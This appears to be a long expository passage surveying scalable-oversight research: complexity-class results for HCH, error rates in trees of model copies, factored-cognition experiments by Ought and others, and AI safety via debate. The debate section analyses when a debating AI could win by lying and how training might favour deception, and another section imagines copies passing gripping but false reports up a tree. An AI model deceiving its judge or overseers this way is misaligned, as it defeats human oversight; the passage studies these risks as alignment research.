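Complexity theory allows a more exact comparison because it sorts problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length *n* of the question. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². PSPACE limits memory in the same way but allows any amount of time. EXP allows the time to grow exponentially, as 2<sup>*n*</sup> does. R contains every yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly, with no limit on time or memory. Each class includes the ones before it.

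Hubinger applied these classes to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumes that Hugh can reliably carry out any procedure in P and nothing harder, that training produces a perfect imitation, and that Hugh only has to write questions and read the replies to use the model. A method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, Hugh has some strategy that makes the perfectly trained model answer correctly, even if he can't check the answer. Imitating Hugh without a tree accesses only P.

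Hubinger's first proof showed that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. Every problem in PSPACE has a program that solves it within the memory limit. Hugh receives a snapshot of the program's memory, carries out one step, and sends the new snapshot to the next copy. When the program halts, the copies pass its answer back along the chain. The chain can be exponentially long, but each snapshot is short enough to read.

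This fails for EXP, because a program that runs for exponentially many steps may fill an exponentially large memory, and no copy could read a snapshot of it. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) avoids snapshots by having copies ask about one memory cell at a time. To find out what a cell held after step *i*, a copy asks what that cell and nearby cells held after step *i* − 1. The step numbers can be enormous, but even 2<sup>100</sup> has only 31 digits, so the questions stay short.

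With pointers, the size of the memory is no longer a limit, because a copy can update one cell and pass on a pointer to the rest. Strong HCH therefore accesses R. Ought reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, noting that recursion with pointers is enough to simulate any computer.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves a close parallel to the weak HCH result for language models that call themselves. If each call has working space *S*(*n*), the system can solve any problem that needs up to exp(O(*S*(*n*))) steps. A model with only one context would need that context to be exponentially long in *S*(*n*). Recursion shortens each context, but the total work can still be exponential.

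All these results are lower bounds on what a perfect system could do, and a commenter on Hubinger's first post questioned whether they help the case for safety. The commenter argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P in practice, so nobody can build the perfect system, and proving things about its behavior does not show that a real system is safe. This objection relied on the unproven assumption that PSPACE is larger than P. Hubinger's later result removes the need for that assumption, because EXP is proven to be larger than P. Another commenter replied that real models will fall short of the optimum, but knowing the optimum is still useful. People trust a learning algorithm more when they have a proof that it converges to the best policy under ideal conditions.

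The second commenter also doubted that P describes what people can do. A person can solve a small puzzle of a type that is intractable in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is easy by the standards of complexity theory. The proofs also have Hugh follow a program that somebody else has written, so they show that a tree can run a suitable program, but not whether Hugh and his copies would think of one.

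They also need every copy to be perfect. A program that ran for 2<sup>100</sup> steps would need at least that many calls, and copies that made one error in every billion billion calls would still make about a trillion errors.

### Size and error

Trees of a practical size have the same trouble on a smaller scale. If each copy asks *b* subquestions and the tree has *d* levels of delegation, the total number of calls is

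$$N=1+b+b^2+\dots+b^d=\frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}.$$

With five subquestions and six levels, *N* is 19,531. If each call goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and any single error spoils the result, the tree is right with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*N*</sup>. To be right 90% of the time, it needs an ε of about 5 in a million. An error rate of one in 10,000, which would be excellent for one worker, gives a correct result only 14% of the time. A seventh level would multiply the number of calls by five and cut the tolerable error rate to a fifth.

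If several copies do each step, each copy can make errors much more often. The table gives the highest error rate each copy can have for the whole tree to be right 90% of the time. It assumes that errors are independent, that the copies doing a step all start from the same replies, and that the wrong copies all give the same answer.

| How the group settles each step | Calls in the whole tree | Tolerable error rate per copy |
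|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 19,531 | 0.0005% |
| Majority of 3 | 58,593 | 0.13% |
| Majority of 5 | 97,655 | 0.8% |
| Majority of 11 | 214,841 | 4.9% |
| First answer to lead by 3 votes | about 61,000 | 1.7% |

The last rule uses the least compute because it adds votes only where copies disagree. Sharing the replies from the level below among voters also reduces the number of calls. If each of three voters ran a separate subtree at every level, the tree would need about 37 million calls.

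*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested this kind of redundancy on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. One copy working alone would need an error rate of about one in ten million moves to have a 90% chance of finishing without a mistake. For each move, the researchers sampled responses, discarded any that looked faulty, and stopped when one candidate move was three votes ahead. The system made every move correctly. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as their theory predicted.

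The moves in this experiment form a chain rather than a tree, but the arithmetic is the same. The puzzle suits voting unusually well because it is already divided into steps, and each step has one right answer, so a program can compare responses exactly. A research question, by contrast, can be split up in many sensible ways, so a vote on the split may be inconclusive. A few of the moves needed many more rounds of voting than the rest, which the researchers saw as a possible concern.

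Shared mistakes limit how much voting can help. If the copies all give the same wrong answer on one step in 10,000, a tree of 19,531 steps is right at most 14% of the time, however many copies vote on each step.

Checking can help where voting cannot, provided that the copy above can recognise a bad reply. Let *e<sub>d</sub>* be the chance that a copy with *d* levels below it gives a wrong answer, and let *s* be the chance that a wrong reply slips past the copy that asked for it. Suppose that a copy that notices a wrong reply can always get a correct replacement. With five subquestions,

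$$e_d\;\le\;\varepsilon+5s\,e_{d-1}.$$

If *s* is below one in five, the effect of an error shrinks with each level it passes up the tree, so *e<sub>d</sub>* never exceeds ε/(1 − 5*s*), however deep the tree is. For example, when copies catch 90% of wrong replies, a tree can be right 90% of the time even if each copy makes its own mistakes on 5% of calls. When they catch only 70%, errors multiply by 1.5 at each level, and a tree with six levels of delegation needs copies with an error rate of about 0.3% to reach the same accuracy.

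Some errors are hard for the delegating copy to catch. It can redo a short multiplication, but it must either trust the conclusion of a long argument or repeat the work. Checking replies also does not help when the question was split badly, because copies can answer every part correctly and still leave out something that nobody asked about. Ought notes that a mistake by the worker at the top makes the overall answer wrong, whatever happens below her.

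Ought also worries about failures that no single worker could notice, even when everyone acts sensibly on what they see. It suggests letting a worker open the record of the entire tree and assign other workers to inspect it. But inspecting a large computation is itself hard to divide into small pieces, so the workers might need the same skill that the inspection was meant to repair. Ought also proposes keeping each worker's notes open after she replies, so that later workers can improve them and pass corrections up and down the tree.

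The assumption that one error spoils everything is pessimistic for some questions. A conclusion that rests on five separate lines of evidence may still hold if one of them is wrong. The assumption fits proofs and computer programs better, since one false step can invalidate the whole.

### Three ways to read HCH

People who disagree about HCH are often discussing different things. *Epistemology of HCH* separates three readings, each with its own standard of criticism.

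Hubinger treats HCH as a *model of computation*. He represents Hugh as a program, or as a black box with stated properties, and asks what the system can compute and with what resources. To challenge his results, a critic has to find a flaw in a proof or show an upper limit on what the tree can do. Abram Demski takes a similar approach in comparing HCH with logical induction, a theory of how an idealised reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims. He found no reason to expect HCH to have logical induction's guarantees of rationality by default, although suitable assumptions about Hugh might provide them. The objection that people are nothing like polynomial-time programs doesn't refute the theorems, but it weakens any conclusions about real people drawn from them.

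HCH can also be read as a *definition of considered judgment*. Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. On this reading, it does not matter that nobody could ever run HCH. To challenge the definition, a critic needs a case where HCH's answer is clearly not what we would mean by the person's considered judgment. Shimi takes an example from Joe Collman's argument about debate. If Hugh cares about the world above all, he may decide that another question is more important than the one he was asked, and reply with a cure for cancer instead. That might be admirable, but it is not his judgment on the question he was asked.

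Finally, HCH can be an *intermediate alignment scheme*, more specific than a definition but short of a design that engineers could build. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, an earlier proposal that defines what people truly want as what they would want if they knew all the facts, had time to consider every option and understood their own biases. That proposal does not specify how a machine should work this out, whereas HCH at least describes a structure to approximate. This reading assumes that the ideal is worth aiming at, and leaves open how closely a real system can approach it and whether the result can compete with other AI systems. Critics can point to cost, accumulating errors, or tasks that people fail to divide. Ought's experiments, which included judging claims about film reviews while seeing only one step of the argument at a time, test HCH in this sense. If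 they failed, that would be evidence against building such a tree, but not against HCH as a definition.

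## Can hard problems be split into small pieces?

A tree of copies can carry out any suitable program, but nobody has such a program for most hard questions. The copies would have to work out how to split the question as they went, and each would have only a few minutes and a small part of the material. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that they could do this.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

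Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, loosely state the hypothesis that complex cognitive tasks can be solved through "recursive decomposition into self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks", each easier than the original. A cognitive task is one that ends in an answer or a piece of information, such as solving a mathematics problem or summarising a story. A subtask is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing what it is for. For example, a person working on one part of a physics problem would not need to know that the problem was about physics. Ordinary teamwork is much less strict, because everyone knows what the team is trying to make.

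A more exact version needs a limit on each worker, a set of questions *C* and a budget of *N* workers. Suppose no worker may spend more than 15 minutes or read more than a page. Write *q<sub>n</sub>*(*Q*) for the quality of the answer that *n* such workers reach on question *Q* when they choose the splits themselves, and *q*\*(*Q*) for the quality of the answer from the best alternative, such as one expert with several months. The hypothesis is then that

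$$\text{for every } Q \text{ in } C,\qquad q_n(Q)\ge q^*(Q)\ \text{ for some } n\le N.$$

The hypothesis would be trivial without the limit on each worker, because a group of 100 can match its best member by letting her do the work alone. It would also be nearly trivial without the budget. If thinking is a kind of computation, an enormous tree with a full description of an expert's brain could simulate it one tiny step at a time, which would satisfy the hypothesis but be useless in practice.

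The choice of *C* causes most of the disagreement. Assembly lines show that people can split some jobs very well. A plan to build safe AI out of trees of agents needs much more, because a single part that nobody can split may block everything else. If a project contains 20 kinds of subproblem and each has a 95% chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them do is only 36%.

The hypothesis is only about capability, so a tree could satisfy it and still behave badly. Researchers want the pieces to be short partly because that makes it easier to collect training data for the copies. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains that a model can learn to deliberate only if there is data on deliberation, and the only concrete way Ought knows to get that data is to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. It is also far easier to record thousands of people working for ten minutes than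 even a few working for ten years.

### Why splitting might work

Ought asks the reader to imagine which questions she could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. She could look up facts and do calculations, but she could not learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Then she gets 100 assistants, each a fast copy of herself with 15 minutes to work. Their replies seem instant to her, so they add 25 hours of work to her 15 minutes. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, the next layer adds 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

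Getting the results back to her is difficult. If she uses all 100 assistants, she has nine seconds per assistant to write a question and read the reply. She would do better to ask a few broad questions and let the copies below split them further, but they need to understand enough of her purpose to do that well.

Christiano and colleagues rely on a weaker assumption than the full hypothesis. In their scheme, a group of copies only has to do better than one copy, because a new model then learns from the group and the process repeats. If each round lets the system handle problems 10% larger, it can handle problems ten times larger after about 25 rounds. But if the gains halve each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never passes about 21%. Splitting therefore has to keep helping on problems harder than any the copies have met before.

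They concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They reply that the new model learns only from the questions and final answers, so it does not have to work the way the group did and may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. A clumsy split would then use a lot of computation during training but would not slow down the finished model. This answers the objection about efficiency, but not the objection that for some problems no group of short-lived workers would reach a good answer, however much computation it used.

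If copies of the model work in sequence, the problem doesn't have to be split in advance, as long as each copy leaves good enough notes for the next. Organisations already get results that no individual could. No one person could design an electric car from scratch, but a manufacturer can divide the job into the battery, the steering, the safety tests and so on, and divide each of those again.

### Ramanujan and the problem of insight

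Some thinking does not seem to break down into steps that could be given to other people. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results and credited his insight to a family goddess. Later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them in explicit steps, but proving a result is different from thinking of it. A forum post, *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan*, asks whether a tree of ordinary reasoners could match an AI that found theorems the way he did. This matters because some of Christiano's safety plans need the reasoners in the tree to collectively know at least as much as the AI they supervise, so that the AI cannot hide anything from them.

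One of the best-known stories about Ramanujan concerns a puzzle. Houses on a street have the numbers 1 to *n*, with *n* between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house, *x*, have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Which house is it? The condition simplifies to

$$x^2=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

A tree could solve this easily. There are 451 possible values of *n*, so 451 copies could each check whether one value makes the right-hand side a perfect square. Only *n* = 288 does, and the house is number 204. But Ramanujan gave a continued fraction that produces the answer for every street that has one. He said that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

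Checking streets one at a time does not lead to that idea, but a tree might still reach a general rule. If the copies search all the shorter streets too, they find that the lengths 1, 8, 49 and 288 work. A copy that sees this list might notice that each new length is six times the last, minus the one before, plus two, and could ask others to prove it. The tree would then have used a search, a guess and a proof in place of an insight. This works here because the search takes little computation and the pattern shows up after four cases. For many of Ramanujan's identities, there was no obvious list to search.

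The post drew two main kinds of reply. One was that a tree could take the theorem-finding AI apart, work out why its methods succeed, and then use them. But understanding a tangled algorithm may take far more work than running it, and might need new mathematics. The other was that Ramanujan's thinking was somewhat like that of other great mathematicians, so a model that could imitate today's Fields medallists (winners of one of the highest honours in mathematics) should be able to imitate him. That may be true, but the insight would then come from the individual copy. The reply gives no reason to think that a million copies of an average mathematics student could have found what Ramanujan found.

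### Context, and splits that require understanding

A more ordinary difficulty is that the parts of a problem affect one another. Christiano and colleagues give the example of identifying the largest risks in carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. One copy could read each page, but a risk may arise only from the combination of details on pages 12 and 80. There are 4,950 pairs of pages and 161,700 sets of three. A tree could check every pair with enough computation, whereas an engineer who has read the whole document might notice the risk because she remembers page 12 when she gets to page 80.

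Engineers often find the solution to a problem outside the part of the project where it appeared. A fault in a sensor may be easiest to fix by changing the software that reads it, and an expensive component may turn out to be unnecessary once somebody asks the customer what the product is for. A team of ten can find such solutions because its members constantly explain things to one another and develop overlapping knowledge of the project. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have the same total hours but would spend most of them catching up on the project.

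The person who splits a problem may need the knowledge she is trying to obtain. A mathematician who asks others to prove three lemmas has already seen that they would be enough to prove her conjecture, and seeing this is often the hardest part of the proof. Similarly, a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract can't ask about a clause he has never heard of, and the lawyer doesn't know which unusual risks matter to the business. An owner who was also a lawyer would probably write a better contract than the two of them together, even though the pair have the same knowledge between them.

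### How far companies are a guide

Critics of factored cognition often point to large organisations, which duplicate work, lose information between departments and adopt plans that few of their members would defend. Most of the people in them are trying to help. If well-meaning people split problems badly in companies, imitations of those people may do the same in a tree of agents. Assembly lines and markets are only partial counterexamples, because somebody who understood the product designed the line, and buyers in a market can compare finished goods without knowing how anyone made them.

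There are good reasons to expect copies of one person to do better than human organisations. Much economic theory about why organisations waste effort assumes that members have conflicting interests, and copies have far fewer of these. They also share the same background and vocabulary, so a short note from one is easier for another to understand. Developers could spend years perfecting one set of instructions for dividing work and then give it to every copy at almost no extra cost, whereas a company has to train each new employee.

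But some of the waste in organisations has little to do with motives. Colleagues who want the same thing still have to find out how much of one another's time and effort a task would take, and which part of a failed project caused the failure. A tree of copies would have to do the same. Good intentions don't prevent bad messages from spreading, either. Suppose one copy in a thousand ignores its question and instead reports that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. A tree with 19,531 calls would produce about 20 such reports. The copies above them have to decide which to pass on, and the reports that reach the top will tend to be the most gripping, whether or not they are true.

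The record of companies therefore makes it less likely that splitting works in general, but it doesn't settle the question because copies differ from employees in too many ways. Ought and its collaborators tried to test the idea more directly.

### Programming by relay

Between September and November 2018, Goldhaber and Evans had volunteers solve programming problems in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes to add to a shared document and program, and then a new player who had not seen any of the work took over. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem.

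The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per problem, so the average relay had about as much time as a lone player would have needed. But some problems got much more time than others, and only 25 had more than five players. No control group worked alone under the same conditions. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than normal work on problems of this kind.

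Reading time is one likely cause. Suppose a problem takes one person *S* minutes, each turn lasts *T* minutes, and a new player needs *r* minutes to catch up. The relay then needs

$$\frac{S}{T-r}\ \text{turns, or}\quad \frac{S\,T}{T-r}\ \text{minutes in all.}$$

A problem that needs 45 minutes of work takes six ten-minute turns, or an hour, if each player reads for two minutes before starting. If each player reads for nine minutes, it takes 45 turns, or seven and a half hours. If reading takes all ten minutes, the relay never finishes. One player reported sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and using the whole turn to read it. With half-hour turns, three players could have finished the same problem in an hour and a half, even with nine minutes of reading each. A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so this obstacle is probably smaller for models than for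 people.

Other failures had less to do with reading speed. The longest relay, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players. They made a lot of progress, but one line of the program recorded the first digit of each number wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and nobody had time for both. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by about one part in a hundred million, which Project Euler does not accept.

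Relay went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. In a problem about prime numbers, somebody wrote that the group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. The next player could write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On a problem called Prize Strings, the third attempt built on the first two and got the right answer. Players also got into the habit of helping their successors by crossing out dead ends and labelling notes so that others could skip them. Some spent whole turns tidying up. Goldhaber and Evans cite research in which people passed on strategies for using a tool but could tell the next user only a limited amount. Trying to pass on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting early.

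The relay was not a strict test of factored cognition, since every player could see the original problem and all the notes. That should have made the task easier than in a tree. But the players had little practice and chose their own methods. Goldhaber later said the experiment had not been very informative about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor results.

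### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought moved on to software called Mosaic, in which each person sees only one node of a tree. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people with such a narrow view could judge an argument that someone else had already split up.

The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of relations between the sexes. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or just as sure that it was false. The expert then defended the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A different expert chose other quotations to rebut each step. None of the judges saw the whole review. One set saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Another set saw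 the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

At least four people judged each step. Ought took the answer at a chosen percentile and accepted the step if that answer was above a chosen threshold. A claim passed only if every step in its tree did. The table gives the results for the settings under which the largest number of true claims passed while precision, the share of passing claims that were true, stayed above 80%.

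| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time. The stepwise method did better than that, but Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, which makes the results look better. The best settings were also extreme: Ought took nearly the lowest answer that anyone gave for each step and accepted the step if that answer was above 23%. When Ought instead took the middle answer and required more than 75%, precision fell to 60% and only a quarter of the true claims passed. Ought also found no clear difference between the two kinds of tree, so the experiment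 did not show that splitting the argument further had helped.

Requiring every step to pass leads to many true claims being rejected. The larger trees had 4.2 steps on average. If judges accept a sound step 81% of the time, and their errors on different steps are independent, only about 42% of sound trees will pass, which is close to the observed rate. The same rule helps reject false claims, because a judge only has to catch one bad step. With a less extreme way of combining answers, nine of the 25 false claims had at least one step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true claims.

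Ought examined the nine false claims that had passed under an intermediate setting. In eight cases, the judges had failed to notice that something was missing. One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no step linked the excitement to the political statement. The rebutting expert could not point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations and the review contained no sentence to quote.

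In another case, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer had meant as insults to immature adults. Ought uses probabilities to describe the general problem. A short quotation *q* can make a false claim *S* look likely (*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6), while the full text *t* makes it very unlikely (*P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1). The correction may depend on details scattered through a 5,000-character review, but the rebuttal has room for only a couple of hundred characters.

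Twelve true claims had failed. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of these failures, and better quality control could presumably prevent many such mistakes. In six cases the evidence was indirect. For example, a reader could tell from one review's description of a film's scenes that the critic liked the film, though no single sentence showed this. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases but had not tried them.

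Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some sound arguments from unsound ones but was brittle, and that judges disagreed widely even about short arguments. It hoped to show in later work that accuracy improves with depth, and that people could eventually judge claims about whole collections of books this way. Some of the failures came from rules that Ought could easily change, such as the ban on rebuttals in the expert's own words. The indirect evidence case is more worrying for the hypothesis, because the expert had read the whole review and still could not break its effect into pieces.

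### What models add

Researchers can use language models to test the drawbacks of splitting on tasks where the right split is known. *Factored Cognition*, an experiment by the open research group EleutherAI, gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. The model either answered directly or worked through the expression in several steps.

| Levels of nesting | Direct answer | Several steps |
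|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Working in steps made the model about four times as accurate at one level and about eleven times as accurate at three, but its accuracy still fell quickly as levels were added. Its accuracy was close to what one would expect if each extra level doubled the number of steps and each step failed independently, which would give 44% at two levels and 19% at three. Splitting made each piece easier, but the model was not reliable enough to get many pieces right in a row. Accurate copies and voting can overcome this, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi experiment, but there too the way to split the problem was known from the start.

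A newer line of work trains models to split problems. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, started from a model with about 7 billion parameters and trained one version of it to divide mathematics problems into subquestions. Another model then attempted each original problem several times using the subquestions. The divider earned a reward if its subquestions were in the correct format and at least one of those attempts was right. It learned from this reward alone, without examples from a stronger model.

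Models that received the subquestions had higher coverage, meaning that at least one of several attempts was more often correct. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models already had the knowledge to solve the problems but often failed to combine it. Detailed subquestions improved the success rate of single attempts more, while vaguer ones improved coverage more, perhaps because they left the model freer to try different approaches.

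Chen and colleagues then used the divider to train a reasoning model from the same starting point. When the reasoner did badly on a problem, it tried again with the subquestions. It then learned to produce any correct solutions from the problem alone, so it no longer needed the subquestions when tested. This is a small version of what Christiano and colleagues hoped for, in which a model learns from split-up work and then solves the problem in one piece. However, some of the solutions followed the subquestions and ignored cases the subquestions hadn't mentioned, so Chen and colleagues had to keep the training on these solutions partly separate from the rest.

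The result weakens the objection that only someone who can already solve a problem can split it. The divider and the solver came from the same model, and the pair did better than the solver had alone. But the solver always saw the whole problem, so the experiment does not show that copies that each see only part of the problem would succeed. The reward also came from known answers, so for a question that nobody can answer, developers would need some other way to tell a good split from a bad one.

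### Which tasks suit a tree

Trees of agents work best when the subtasks are known in advance, someone can check each piece without redoing the whole task, and each worker needs to know little about the rest of the problem. The experiments differ considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

| Task | Source of the split | Check on each piece | What a worker must know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
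| Tower of Hanoi | The rules of the puzzle | One right move, so votes are easy to compare | The position of the discs | No mistakes in over a million moves |
| Nested arithmetic | The brackets | Redo a short sum | One small expression | Large gains, but accuracy falls with depth |
| Claims about reviews | An expert who read the review | Opinions that vary widely | Often the tone of the whole review | Slightly to moderately better than chance |
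| Project Euler by relay | The players | Few checks before the final answer | The problem, the notes and the program | 4 of 40 solved |

The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from a few experiments that also differ in who did the work, how long they had and how much practice they got. The three features tend to occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Nested arithmetic suggests that a known split and a small context are not enough if the pieces are unreliable. When the meaning depends on the whole text, even an expert's split does not seem to help much, as with the film reviews.

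People can sometimes give a task these features. The player who asked for a fast primality test turned part of a confusing problem into one that anybody could do, and the next player could have checked the test on numbers already known to be prime. Software teams similarly agree on what each component should accept and return, and write tests for it before writing the component itself. This takes the most skill at the start, when nobody yet knows what the components should be, so one person or model may need to study the whole problem for a long time before the work can be divided among a tree of agents. If that first stage needs more than a short-lived copy can manage, the hypothesis is false for that problem, even if the later stages are easy to divide.

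## Debate: two copies argue before a weaker judge

A tree of agents works through every part of a question. In a debate, two copies of a model defend their answers before a judge, who follows only the line of argument on which they disagree. The judge can know much less than the debaters, as long as the judge can tell who is right once the disagreement is small enough.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the simplest version as a game between two agents with a human judge.

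1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge also needs instructions. One suggestion is to give the win to the agent who said "the most useful true thing".

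Developers would train the agents by self-play, the method that produced the strongest Go programs. One model plays both sides of many debates, and training adjusts it to win more often. Its opponent improves at the same rate, so the game keeps getting harder. A second model can learn to predict the human's verdicts and judge most of the training games, which saves human time. After training, users can skip the debate and take the answer from step 2, because the model should have learned to open with the answer it could best defend.

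The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind. It should not stop when the judge first feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and then sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

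The judge never hears about beaches, average temperatures or most of the world's other destinations. If Alaska were a poor choice for one of those reasons, Bob would have done better to raise it. An agent also loses if it changes its answer halfway through. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would be admitting that Bali was better than Alaska.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible destinations and the judge can compare any two. A tree of agents could find the best one with a knockout tournament, which takes 999 comparisons. With two perfect debaters, the judge makes only one comparison. Alice names a destination, Bob names an alternative, and the judge compares the two. Alice names the best destination because Bob would beat any other choice by naming a better one.

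The single comparison is informative only because of who chose it. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, made this point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side argued well and raised the relevant criticisms. An amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play, but would learn little if one of them wasn't trying.

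### Why honesty might win

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The claim has at least three premises: the honest side can find the flaw in a false answer, the judge can recognise the flaw when the argument reaches it, and training produces agents that play well.

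The first two premises have to hold at the same time. Suppose a liar wins unless the opponent finds the flaw and the judge recognises it. If the opponent finds 80% of flaws and the judge recognises 80% of those, the liar wins 36% of the time. An honest agent facing an equally good honest opponent wins half the time, so training will favour honesty. But if both figures are 70%, the liar wins 51% of the time and training will favour lying.

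Using two copies of one model helps with the first premise, because neither side is cleverer than the other. But some false arguments have flaws that neither copy can find. Barnes also describes knowledge that is hard to bring into a debate. A model may rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training data. If its opponent disputes the rule, the judge could check it only by going through the data.

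The judge may decide wrongly because of prejudice or because a good speaker makes a false argument sound right. Barnes thinks this is a real problem, but she doesn't take the poor quality of political debate as strong evidence against the method, because few people have tried to design debates that favour the truth. Debates between AI copies can also have rules that human debates cannot. For example, developers can save a copy of a debater early in the debate and question it later. The saved copy doesn't know how the argument has developed, so a debater that has changed its story is easier to catch.

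Nobody has proved that self-play reaches good play in this game. The agents might become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then start losing to lies again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of another way training can fail. Alice chooses between two arguments about a single yes-or-no question. One establishes the correct answer whatever Bob replies. If she makes the other, the judge accepts whichever answer Bob gives. Alice doesn't know which argument is which and learns only from the verdicts.

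If Alice starts with the wrong answer and the useless argument, Bob can beat her by giving the opposite answer. But if he repeats her answer, she wins, so she has no reason to change and stays wrong for as long as the game goes on. If she picks her first answer and argument at random, this happens a quarter of the time. Bob might play this badly if his training only minimises his worst-case losses, because a perfect Alice would beat him whatever he did. The fix is to ignore his losses in rounds he couldn't have won, so that he has a reason to win the others.

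In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even with the better scoring, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth are wrong at most once. These examples show that a game can be a poor way to teach honesty even if perfect players would be honest, but they are constructed and don't show how often real training would fail in the same way.

### From one argument to many rounds

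The mathematical case for debate uses the same complexity classes as the results on trees of agents. It replaces the human judge with a program *H* that always finishes in polynomial time, the limit that defines P. Given a question *q* and the debaters' statements, *H* returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does.

Without debaters, the judge can answer only the questions in P, those that *H* can work out alone. If Alice can make one statement *x*, the judge can settle any question whose answer is yes exactly when *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 for some *x*. These questions make up the class NP. For example, it may be very hard to tell whether a university can fit its exams into one week without a clash, but if Alice produces a one-week timetable, the judge only has to check that no student has two exams at once.

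Finding the best holiday is different, because no single statement proves that nothing better exists. Let Alice choose a destination *x* and Bob a rival *y*, and let *H* return 1 if *x* is at least as good as *y*. Alice wins against perfect play if there is an *x* that beats or equals every *y*:

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

Alice's move corresponds to "there exists" because she needs only one good choice, and Bob's corresponds to "for all" because her choice has to survive anything he says. Each further statement adds another quantifier to the formula.

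| Statements before the verdict | Alice can win if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| One | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number *n* | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) = 1 | Σ<sub>*n*</sub>P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of *q* | The same, with more steps | PSPACE |

The last row is the main result, since PSPACE limits memory but not time. A small version of a counting example from the paper shows how a short debate can cover so much computation.

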